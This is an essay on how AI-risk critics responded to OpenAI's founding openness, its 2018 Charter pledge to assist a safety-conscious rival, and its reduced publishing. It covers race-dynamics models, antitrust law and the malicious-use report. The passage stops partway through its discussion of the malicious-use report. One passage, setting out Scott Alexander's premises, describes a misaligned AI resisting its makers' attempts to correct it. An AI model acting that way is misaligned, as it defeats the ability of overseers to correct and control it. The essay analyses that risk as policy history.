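# How AI-risk critics reacted to OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the withholding of GPT-2

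## Objections to OpenAI's openness before 2018

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. In April 2018 it published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI promised in it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building advanced AI first, and said it would publish less of its research in the future. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that writes text by predicting one word at a time, and cited the Charter when it held back the full version.

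The 2018 Charter and the withholding of GPT-2 both departed from OpenAI's founding plan to share its work with everyone. They also partly followed what a number of critics had urged since the week OpenAI launched. These critics believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that OpenAI's plan made a catastrophe more likely. To judge whether OpenAI conceded to them or only adopted their language, readers need to know what it promised in 2015 and what the critics objected to.

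### What the founders promised

In its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders also discussed AI that could match human performance on virtually every intellectual task, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI later defined AGI in the Charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders thought human-level AI could benefit society enormously, or damage it just as badly "if built or used incorrectly", and they did not claim to know when it would arrive.

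Altman went further when he and Musk spoke to the journalist Steven Levy at the launch. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said it would be open source and available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that many AIs would hold a rogue in check, just as most people are good and together contain the bad ones, but that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly stronger than all the others if it went wrong. Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. The founders therefore saw openness as a safety policy. They feared that one company, most obviously Google, would control an AI that nobody else could match.

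"Open" could mean publishing papers, source code or model weights. A paper explains a method, and source code lets other people carry it out, though they may still have to train a model themselves. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. OpenAI's 2015 announcement mentioned papers and code but not weights, whose release became the point of dispute with GPT-2.

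### Publishing for the careless

Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that the founders were worrying about the wrong threat. A Dr. Evil who could make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) obey him would already have solved the hardest part of the problem, which is controlling it at all. Alexander instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first.

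Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the safety tests saves time. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the ablest researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. He argued that open publication removes this advantage. If Dr. Good's team works out the principles of AI and posts them online, but waits to build a superintelligence until it has finished the safety work, Dr. Amoral can download the results and build one without waiting. The least careful person with enough computing power then determines how soon a superintelligence is built.

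The argument rests on two premises that Alexander stated explicitly. The first is what he called a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to beyond that of any human in a very short time. The second is that AI is difficult to control. A machine with a badly chosen goal would keep pursuing it even if it understood that its makers had meant something else, and it might resist their attempts to correct it. Its makers could then learn little about a much stronger successor by testing a weak system. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because many roughly equal AIs would exist side by side and the main question would be who controls them.

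He then went through the harms that openness was supposed to prevent and found none large enough to justify it. Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopolist, but competitors overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so he thought it would be an odd thing for the rich to keep to themselves. Governments break up companies that grow too strong. Even a world run by Google seemed to him nowhere near as bad as human extinction. He closed with a comparison to nuclear weapons. The United States briefly had a monopoly on them and mostly failed to exploit it. If a government had feared that monopoly so much that it sent plans for unstable super-bombs to every library, he argued, everyone would probably have died.

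That comparison will persuade only readers who already accept its premises, since the imagined bombs tend to go off in their builders' hands. Someone who expects AI to be controllable has no reason to see AI that way, and can reasonably fear a monopolist more. But the founders had not shown that AI would be easy to control either. Altman's picture of many AIs policing one another depends on their owners being able to direct them.

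Alexander did not accuse the founders of bad faith. Several of them had read the same books he had. He had heard from people in the field that competition was intensifying, and he suspected that OpenAI was a desperate gamble by relatively careful people who feared that others would overtake them. He hoped that they had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

### Tightening the race

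The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the subject its first long academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He concentrated on competition between developers, and examined how openness affects what writers on AI risk call race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut safety work in order to finish first. He concluded that the effect depends on the period in question.

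Bostrom defined openness as releasing source code promptly into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought it would probably do more good than harm in the short run because it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost, although military uses and job losses gave some cause for concern. The effect over a somewhat longer period is less clear, because firms that cannot profit from their discoveries may invest less in making them. Even so, he guessed that one laboratory becoming more open would speed up progress slightly, and that faster progress would be welcome for some time to come.

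Bostrom worried that openness would tighten the race in the last stretch before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, so more of them will be near the front at the same time, and a leader with rivals close behind cannot easily stop. Bostrom supposed that the methods for controlling an AI might need six months of further work after the rest of the system was running. A team with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but a team with a week's lead would lose first place, perhaps to somebody less careful. A larger field is also more likely to include at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards. Close competition further discourages safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of the others can choose the safe one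 and stay in front.

Bostrom also disputed the founders' hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. He argued that laboratories that share code would tend to build similar machines, which might all have the same flaw. He added that a group of AIs would have no particular reason to act in the interests of humans.

The paper is more even-handed than its later reputation among OpenAI's critics might suggest. Bostrom allowed that outsiders might catch dangers a developer had blinded itself to, and that developers have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. He favoured openness about safety techniques almost without reservation, and generally welcomed it about an organisation's goals and governance. He also thought the value of openness depended partly on whose welfare counts, since people alive now stand to gain from AI arriving early in a way that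 future generations do not. And the case against publishing code and science might not yet apply in 2016. If AGI was far off, anything a laboratory released would have spread by the time it mattered, so a laboratory could start open and become closed later.

Other people concerned with AI safety were also divided. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, that some feared leaving AGI to one company while others feared its misuse. Krakovna wanted a compromise in which developers would decide item by item what to release. They would share papers and data fairly freely, because outsiders can seldom rebuild a system from these alone, but would never release all the code needed to run an AGI.

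In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman extended the race objection from OpenAI's publishing to its existence. He argued that Google's laboratory DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have taken time to check its work until a credible competitor appeared. Altman had given the founders' answer before OpenAI existed, in a May 2015 email to Musk included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The two sides therefore disagreed about what would have happened without OpenAI. A second laboratory did harm if DeepMind would have kept its lead and used it to be careful, but much less if other competitors were coming anyway.

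The two objections call for different remedies. Publishing less would answer much of Alexander's objection and make the race less close, in the way Bostrom described. It would not address Hoffman's objection, because a laboratory that keeps its research secret is still competing. Only some willingness to drop out of the race would do that.

### Critics who wanted the opposite

An AI-risk critic is someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and objects to OpenAI's strategy for that reason. Alexander and Hoffman clearly fit this definition. Bostrom supplied much of the reasoning, though he was evaluating a policy rather than attacking OpenAI.

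OpenAI also had critics among machine-learning researchers, many of whom wanted more openness for scientific and professional reasons. Published code and models let other scientists check a result and build on it, and publishing builds a researcher's reputation. Many of these researchers gave superintelligence little thought. One commenter under Hoffman's post claimed that most people in the field regarded those who worried about it as "uneducated cranks"; another, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, disagreed and recalled lunchtime debates on the question. These comments are weak evidence about a whole profession, but they do show that these researchers and the AI-risk critics were distinct groups.

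The same act can please AI-risk critics and offend advocates of openness. Researchers who accused OpenAI of secrecy when it withheld GPT-2 were not accusing it of neglecting catastrophic risk, and some thought it had taken far-fetched risks too seriously. Their anger is therefore not evidence that AI-risk critics were dissatisfied. Because a person can belong to both groups, objections have to be classified by the reasons given rather than by the critic's job.

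### What would count as a concession

The Charter and the handling of GPT-2 would each count as a concession if OpenAI changed its position because of an objection and gave something up by doing so.

Whether OpenAI changed its position by publishing less depends on which of its early statements one takes as the starting point. Altman told Levy that everything would be available to everyone, but the launch announcement only encouraged researchers to publish. Within weeks Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, said that the company was not obliged to share everything, and in January 2016 Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, called everything except the mission a tactic. Publishing less reversed what Altman had told Levy, but by Brockman's account it was a change of tactics that he had given notice of.

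An email exchange from the court case between Musk and Altman, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), is unusually direct evidence on whether OpenAI changed because of the objection. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous". Hassabis had an interest in saying so, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, took the essay seriously. He summarised its argument accurately and wrote that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was for the time being the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", with Altman and Brockman copied. When OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's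 message in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit, it replaced the remark about recruitment with an ellipsis.

Alexander's objection reached OpenAI's leaders within three weeks of his essay's publication, more than two years before the Charter. This supports the view that they listened to him. It also weakens any claim that critics brought about the change in 2018, because Sutskever already expected OpenAI to become less open. It is unclear from the emails whether he held that view before he read the essay.

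Publishing less makes it harder for a laboratory to hire talented researchers, who, as Bostrom observed, prefer employers that let them publish. But a company can also earn more from methods it keeps to itself, so a laboratory might publish less for that reason alone and describe the decision as caution. Bostrom also pointed out that openness which a laboratory can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of AI. Similarly, if OpenAI could drop a promise of restraint as soon as keeping it became a burden, its critics had little reason to rely on it.

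## The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI published the Charter on 9 April 2018. Most of it concerns broad aims, but one passage comes closer to answering Hoffman's objection that a second laboratory makes a race more likely than anything OpenAI had written before. OpenAI wrote that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

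Companies do not normally promise to help a competitor win. The promise's value to people worried about a race depends on when it would apply and who would decide that.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI defined neither "value-aligned" nor "safety-conscious". A value-aligned project presumably shares the Charter's other aims, chiefly that AGI should benefit all of humanity and should not "unduly concentrate power". A safety-conscious project might be a laboratory that employs some safety researchers or, by a much higher standard, one that would delay a launch for a year on their advice. Some such condition is sensible, since helping a reckless rival finish sooner would be worse than doing nothing. But it also means that OpenAI would keep competing in the race Alexander feared, against a Dr. Amoral who skips the safety tests.

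The condition also makes the pledge depend partly on what OpenAI thinks of its rivals, and its leaders did not think highly of them. In an email of 31 January 2018, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". He did not name the institutions. If OpenAI regarded the leading laboratory's safety work as a fig leaf, it could decide that the pledge did not cover that laboratory.

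The rival must also come close to AGI "before we do". When two laboratories are roughly level, each can say that the other is not ahead. The promise also depends on how OpenAI defines AGI. The draft that Altman sent Musk a week before publication defined it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work, but the published version omits "creative". Much paid work is physical or routine, so the change may have made the definition harder to meet and delayed the point at which OpenAI would have to stop competing.

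OpenAI's one indication of what "close" means was that a typical trigger "might be" a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is the most precise phrase in the pledge, although "typical" and "might" leave OpenAI free to use some other test. Estimating the probability well would require knowledge of the rival's unpublished work. The rival might hide its progress, or exaggerate it so that OpenAI would stop competing. Even people at OpenAI were unsure how far away AGI was. Two weeks after the Charter came out, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed about the company, told him that rapid progress by OpenAI's program for the video game Dota was making staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

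If the forecast were right, two years' notice would give Bostrom's imaginary team, which needed six more months to make its AI controllable, plenty of time. But the forecast could easily come too late, because in the hard takeoff that Alexander had in mind, a laboratory might not look likely to succeed until shortly before it did.

The Charter also leaves open what OpenAI would do then. OpenAI promised to settle the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", but the rival might refuse to agree, for instance because it did not want a competitor's engineers looking at its code. "Stop competing" could mean ending all work on AGI, or merely keeping a product off the market. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's new profit-making arm. The draft described the company as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" even if investors got nothing. A merger would end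 the competition between the two, but willingness to merge is a weaker promise than a commitment to stop competing, because no merger happens if the two sides cannot agree on terms.

OpenAI left itself to judge when the promise applied. It named no outside panel and gave employees and rivals no procedure for arguing that the time had come. The vague definitions have a reasonable defence, since nobody in 2018 knew who the rival would be and an exact test might have bound OpenAI to help the wrong people. That defence is weaker for the lack of a named judge, because OpenAI could have said who would decide before it knew who the rival was.

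### Where the idea came from

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it had refined its strategy over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the company. It did not name them, so outside critics may have influenced the pledge. The more specific evidence points to Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. Tech Brew reported that Amodei's notes show him pressing for a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter. If the pledge was a concession, it may have been one to an employee who shared some of the critics' fears, and only indirectly to the critics.

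Brockman's January email contained much of the thinking behind the pledge ten weeks before OpenAI published it. Musk had written earlier that day that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the "moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and take safety seriously, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". It should also communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. Brockman used this Cold War slogan, which meant preferring a communist victory to nuclear war, to say that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race.

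Someone who regards the Charter as rhetoric can point to Brockman's words "biggest tool" and "communicate". He plainly expected a reputation for restraint to help OpenAI. But he was writing in private, and he argued that racing to the end would be a mistake in itself. The privacy is slightly weaker evidence of sincerity because he was writing to Musk, who also worried about dangerous AI and whose support he wanted. OpenAI's leaders most likely believed what they wrote and also thought it would help OpenAI.

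The pledge required nothing of OpenAI in 2018, and wouldn't until somebody else was close to AGI. Musk, who had left the board in February, answered Altman's draft in less than an hour with only the words "Sounds fine".

### First readings in 2018

On the day the Charter appeared, a user called wunan posted a link to it on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, according to *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018), an online chronology. One reader found it "pretty encouraging", writing that OpenAI's goals had seemed dubious or confusing a few years earlier but that these principles at least looked reasonable. The reader had not followed OpenAI closely enough to judge whether it could stick to them. Another reader doubted that OpenAI had changed course much, because its staff had always treated openness as conditional.

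In June a LessWrong user raised the question of sincerity in an open thread, writing that the Charter sounded like very good and fairly important news and was "distinct from trying to merely appease critics". The user had not seen anyone on the site mention it, and wondered whether it was naive to be so pleased. wunan's link was already two months old, and that an interested reader had missed it suggests the Charter had not caused much discussion.

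Rohin Shah welcomed the Charter most warmly. He wrote a weekly newsletter summarising research on how to make AI do what people want, and he listed the Charter among that week's highlights, saying he was "very excited" by it. He quoted the pledge and took it as a sign that the most important developers could be brought to cooperate, and in particular to avoid a race.

All of these people took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and on balance they approved. None of them examined the condition that would trigger the promise or asked who would decide whether it had been met. They were also not the people who had argued against OpenAI, so their approval does not show that its critics were satisfied.

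Neither the best-known writers on AI risk nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) seems to have given a direct public verdict on the Charter at the time. By early May, *Timeline of OpenAI* listed discussions on LessWrong, Reddit and Hacker News and one news article, but no response by Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord, MIRI or its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s. Their silence could mean approval, indifference or a wish to wait and see.

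The news article, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), opened with OpenAI's intention to build machines smarter than people, which some regard as the field's Holy Grail and others as Pandora's Box. A reader who agreed with Hoffman might have considered that intention more important than the promise to stop competing too, since a laboratory that promises to leave a race in its last stage is also announcing that it will compete until then.

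### Why leaving a race could make it safer

The reasoning behind such a promise is older than OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to make the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

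A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Armstrong and colleagues found that the winner's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

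The formula comes from comparing the runner-up's expected payoffs from overtaking the leader and from letting it win. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Its chance of success is then just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff because it values its own success at 1. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore takes precautions only up to that level.

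Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and that teams A, B and C have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. A leads B by 0.2, so its safety level is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If A chose 0.5 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.3. B could then expect almost 0.3 from winning, compared with 0.25 from letting A win, so it would overtake A. With A at 0.4, B can expect no more than 0.2 either way, so it has no reason to overtake.

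The table shows what happens if one team drops out. Armstrong and colleagues did not model one team helping another, so the row in which B adds 0.1 to A's capability extends their model. They did recommend joint projects and mergers to reduce the danger.

| What happens | Leader and nearest rival | Lead | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three teams race | A 0.9, B 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
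| B stops | A 0.9, C 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B stops and helps A | A 1.0, C 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C stops, B races on | A 0.9, B 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

B gains by withdrawing because it was going to lose anyway and benefits somewhat if A succeeds. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 when all three race to 0.3 when it stops, and to 0.4 when it also helps. On these numbers, a laboratory in B's position should be glad to make the promise.

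Keeping the promise is harder. A will choose a safety level of 0.6 only if it is sure that B will stay out. Once A has slowed down, B could return with a safety level just under 0.4 and win, for a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying out. A leader who foresees this will not slow down in exchange for a promise that B can break. The pledge therefore needs to be hard to reverse, and nothing in the Charter made it so.

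The benefit also depends on how far C is behind B. If C had a capability of 0.68, B's withdrawal would increase A's lead only from 0.2 to 0.22, and its safety level from 0.4 to 0.44. In a crowded field, one laboratory's withdrawal makes little difference unless several others have made the same promise.

The Charter also says that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI, which may matter as much as the pledge. In the model's terms, OpenAI was claiming to feel little enmity. If enmity among all three teams fell from 0.5 to 0.2, A could choose complete safety even with everybody still racing. If only B's enmity fell that far, competition from C would still limit A's safety level to 0.6, the same as if B had stopped competing. But A would have to believe that B did not mind losing, and B's saying so is weak evidence.

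The trigger fits the model less well. To apply it, OpenAI would need to know how close its rival was, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is again 0.5. By their formulas, three teams that know one another's capabilities face an average chance of disaster of about 53 per cent. If no team knows even its own capability, the figure is 33 per cent. Removing one team lowers these figures to about 42 per cent and zero, respectively. OpenAI promised to wait until a winner was in sight, but in this example a team reduces the risk more by leaving before anyone knows who is ahead.

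These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, every team knows how dangerous its system is, but a real laboratory may wrongly believe its AI is safe, and then a longer lead will not make it more careful.

### The need to be at the cutting edge

Directly after the pledge, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. This does not strictly contradict the pledge, since a laboratory can compete for years and then stop. The model even gives some support for combining the two, because a laboratory has to be near the front for its withdrawal to matter. When C drops out, nothing changes, because A was never worried about C.

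The same arithmetic also supports Hoffman. Without B, A would have led C by 0.3 and could have maintained a safety level of 0.6. B's entry reduced that level to 0.4, and its withdrawal only restores it to 0.6. B makes the world safer than if it had never entered only if it also helps A.

Altman answered this kind of objection by saying that somebody would build AGI anyway, so it might as well be someone other than Google. If he was right, and another team, D, would have had a capability of 0.7 whether or not B existed, then B did no harm by entering. But B would also do no good by stopping, because D would still be close behind A. Stopping can only undo whatever harm the laboratory did by joining the race. Anyone who thinks OpenAI's entry was harmless should therefore expect little from its promise to stop and care mainly about its promise to assist.

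Staying at the cutting edge is also expensive, and OpenAI said in the Charter that it would need "substantial resources". In the weeks before publication, Altman was already considering letting large companies invest in OpenAI for a return capped at fifty times their money. Brockman wanted to expand from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. Investors and employees would stand to lose a great deal if the company stopped competing just before AGI. OpenAI promised to minimise conflicts of interest, but its plan for staying at the cutting edge was bound to create them. Tech Brew reported that when Microsoft invested in 2019, it obtained a veto over any merger under the pledge.

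### Whether the promise is legal

A promise not to compete may also be against the law. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined the pledge, which they called the Assist Clause, under European Union law. Both worked on catastrophic risks at Cambridge and wanted to find lawful ways for laboratories to cooperate. They concluded that the pledge could breach Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the rule can apply to American companies whose agreements affect trade in Europe.

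The article covers only agreements, so a promise OpenAI made entirely on its own falls outside it. But regulators interpret "agreement" broadly. Hua and Belfield warned that if other laboratories published similar pledges in response to the Charter, an authority might treat the exchange as a common understanding. In a 2016 case about container shipping, the European Commission took the preliminary view that companies could breach the rule by publicly announcing future price rises, without any direct agreement. Companies can also breach the rule by reaching an understanding, even if they never act on it.

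Carrying out the pledge is riskier. If OpenAI joined the leader's research project, the authorities would probably examine this as an agreement between competitors. They would be most concerned if each company could have built the technology alone, it was nearly ready, and no strong competitor remained. OpenAI wrote the pledge for more or less these circumstances. The rules that Hua and Belfield analysed automatically exempted some research partnerships, but if the new technology improved on an existing one, the partners' combined share of the existing market could not exceed 25 per cent. A leader in AI might well exceed that share on its own.

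Companies can also ask for an individual exemption. They have to prove that their cooperation brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that nothing less restrictive would achieve them, and that some effective competition survives. Safety could count as a benefit, but it is difficult to show that AI becomes safer because fewer companies are racing, when competition law generally assumes that such races produce better products. Hua and Belfield also described the requirement to preserve competition as a catch-22, because an arrangement that leaves more competitors is easier to defend in law but does less to slow the race.

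They answered their own objection with advice on how to reduce the risk. OpenAI should not try to persuade competitors to adopt the pledge. When the time comes, it should act alone if possible, by slowing its research, moving staff from building AGI to safety work, or putting them on leave. If it does cooperate with the leader, it should start early, combine skills the two companies do not share, and continue some research of its own.

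This advice saves only part of the pledge. OpenAI can stop competing without anyone's consent, but it can hardly assist a rival without an agreement, and it promised "case-by-case agreements". In the example above, stopping alone raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.6, and the further rise to 0.8 depends on help. The advice not to recruit other laboratories also has a drawback. In 2018 nobody knew who would be leading when AGI came near. OpenAI's pledge applies only if OpenAI is behind, so the danger would fall further if every serious competitor had made the same promise.

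Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, raised the same concern about American law, where section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead pointed out that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter laboratories from cooperating, even when the fear is unfounded, and proposed that the United States government create legal protection for joint work on safety. Felstead also quoted a 2024 submission to a United States government agency in which Anthropic made a more modest request, for guidance from regulators on what safety coordination the existing antitrust laws allow.

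## The Charter's warning that OpenAI would publish less

In 2015 Alexander had objected that open publication gives a careful laboratory's work to careless ones. The obvious remedy was to publish less, and OpenAI said in the last paragraph of the Charter that it expected to do so. It committed to providing "public goods" that would help society on the way to AGI. At the time these included "publishing most of our AI research", but OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would become more important.

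### What OpenAI committed itself to

The Charter of 9 April 2018 changed what outsiders could expect OpenAI to publish. OpenAI had launched with a policy of encouraging publication, and it now announced exceptions to that policy and predicted that they would become more common. Its practice did not change that day, as it still published most of its research, though the word "most" implies that it was already withholding some.

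OpenAI worded this much more loosely than the stop-and-assist pledge, writing "we expect" instead of "we commit". It could therefore publish as much or as little as it liked without breaking a commitment. OpenAI did not explain which kinds of results it might withhold, who would decide, or whether it would tell anyone when it held something back. "Traditional publishing" presumably meant papers and code, and OpenAI did not mention weights.

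The part about safety research is somewhat firmer. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI committed to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research across the field, which it could hardly do without sharing that research. In 2016 Bostrom had similarly favoured openness about safety techniques and more caution about other work as AGI came closer. But a better understanding of how to control an AI may also help someone build a stronger one, so the same paper could belong in both categories.

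OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. It did not mention protecting its revenue or its lead over other laboratories. Anyone who believed the Charter would have expected OpenAI to publish a harmless result even if it was commercially valuable.

### Signs before the Charter

The LessWrong reader who doubted in 2018 that OpenAI had changed course much had good evidence, because two of OpenAI's leading researchers had described the limits of its openness within weeks of its launch. When an interviewer asked Karpathy what would happen if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, he replied that "we'd have to talk about it" and compared the case to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique whose ethics scientists had recently met in Washington to discuss. He admitted that OpenAI's name was in that sense a misnomer, but said it would share its work by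 default.

Brockman's statement of January 2016 was more specific. He gave a commercial example of a reason for secrecy, which was that an important collaboration might require OpenAI to write proprietary code for a company, and said this would be a very rare exception. He also promised that safety would come first in an irreconcilable conflict, and that OpenAI would be open about any change of approach unless announcing it was itself unsafe. By that standard OpenAI behaved well in April 2018, since it gave notice of a change before making it.

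Karpathy and Brockman were talking about what OpenAI might do. Sutskever was more definite about becoming less open in his January 2016 email, where he called it "totally OK to not share the science". He was answering Hassabis's message about Alexander's essay, and in the copy that Internal Tech Emails reproduced, Musk's "Yup" came less than an hour after that message. Sutskever probably already held the view and the essay prompted him to write it down, though he could have changed his mind in that time.

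His reading of "open" as a promise to share the benefits of AI also fits the Charter closely. The Charter's first principle is that OpenAI will use any influence it has over AGI for the benefit of all. Publishing comes last, as one of several public goods.

OpenAI first made the email public in March 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reported that Musk had accused the company of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, and that the email showed he had accepted a less open OpenAI eight years earlier. OpenAI chose a message that helped its case, so the email is a poor guide to what all the founders thought.

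At least one organisation that had objected to the founding plan noticed a shift well before the Charter. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on the risks of advanced AI, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it had disagreed with OpenAI's account of the risks at the launch. It thought that distributing AI broadly might reduce them, but that limiting its distribution might do so instead if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since published material consistent with the second possibility, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements".

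If a sympathetic critic was already satisfied by March 2017, the 2018 Charter can hardly be the reason. The grant did give people worried about AI risk a way to influence the Charter from inside OpenAI. According to Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, the grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would oversee safety and governance with one other member. No public record shows what, if anything, he contributed to the publication clause.

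Hoffman was much more critical of the grant. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman described it as buying a board seat and feared that OpenAI would draw money and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on controlling superintelligence.

### The report on malicious use

A different argument for secrecy appeared seven weeks before the Charter in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which examined how criminals, propagandists and governments might use AI to do harm within about five years. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who reportedly also pressed for the pledge to assist a rival. Many of the others came from institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied catastrophic risks, including Bostrom's.

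Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should "abstain from or merely delay publishing of some findings" for security reasons, and left the question open. Their model was computer security, where a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a program usually tells its makers first and publishes only after they have had time to repair it. They also asked what would count as a repair in AI, and had no answer. If a program can write convincing lies, there may be no flaw to fix, and a delay only helps if people use the time to prepare for them.

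The paper pointed out that a laboratory can choose how much to publish. It can share a vague description of what it has achieved, an outline of the algorithm, or the full source code with a trained model and instructions. The less it shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which deters honest researchers as well as some criminals.

Another option was "central access," in which customers use an AI that runs on the developer's computers and never receive the code. The developer can then limit how fast people use it and forbid harmful uses. But the developer also gains power over everyone who depends on the AI, and some participants in the workshop that led to the report thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI partly to prevent that concentration.

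Brundage and colleagues wrote that nobody should use the risk of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger required, for instance when the real motive was "corporate competitiveness". They said laboratories that published less should give their reasons publicly, so that others could judge those reasons. The Charter meets this standard only in general terms. It cites "safety and security concerns", but nobody can assess that reason until OpenAI says which result it is withholding and what harm it fears.

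Nine days after the Charter appeared, Clark discussed the report before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) argued that traditional controls seemed not to apply to AI, because it is software that spreads easily, runs on ordinary hardware and has developers all over the world. He said developers therefore needed new norms, so that they would "think twice before releasing something" that others could easily put to harmful use. His main example was deepfakes, videos in which AI puts one person's face on another's body. He submitted the Charter along with his testimony.

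Unlike a maker of deepfakes, Alexander's careless Dr. Amoral means no harm; he causes a catastrophe because he is in a hurry. Brundage and colleagues called a race to the bottom on safety "real, important, and urgent" but deliberately left it out of their study. The fear of misuse came partly from people who thought others worried too much about machines with the wrong goals. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane traced the first use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" to a 2016 post by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow. Goodfellow considered it "dangerously limited" to think that the defence against malicious AI was to align its goals with ours, since people's own goals conflict.

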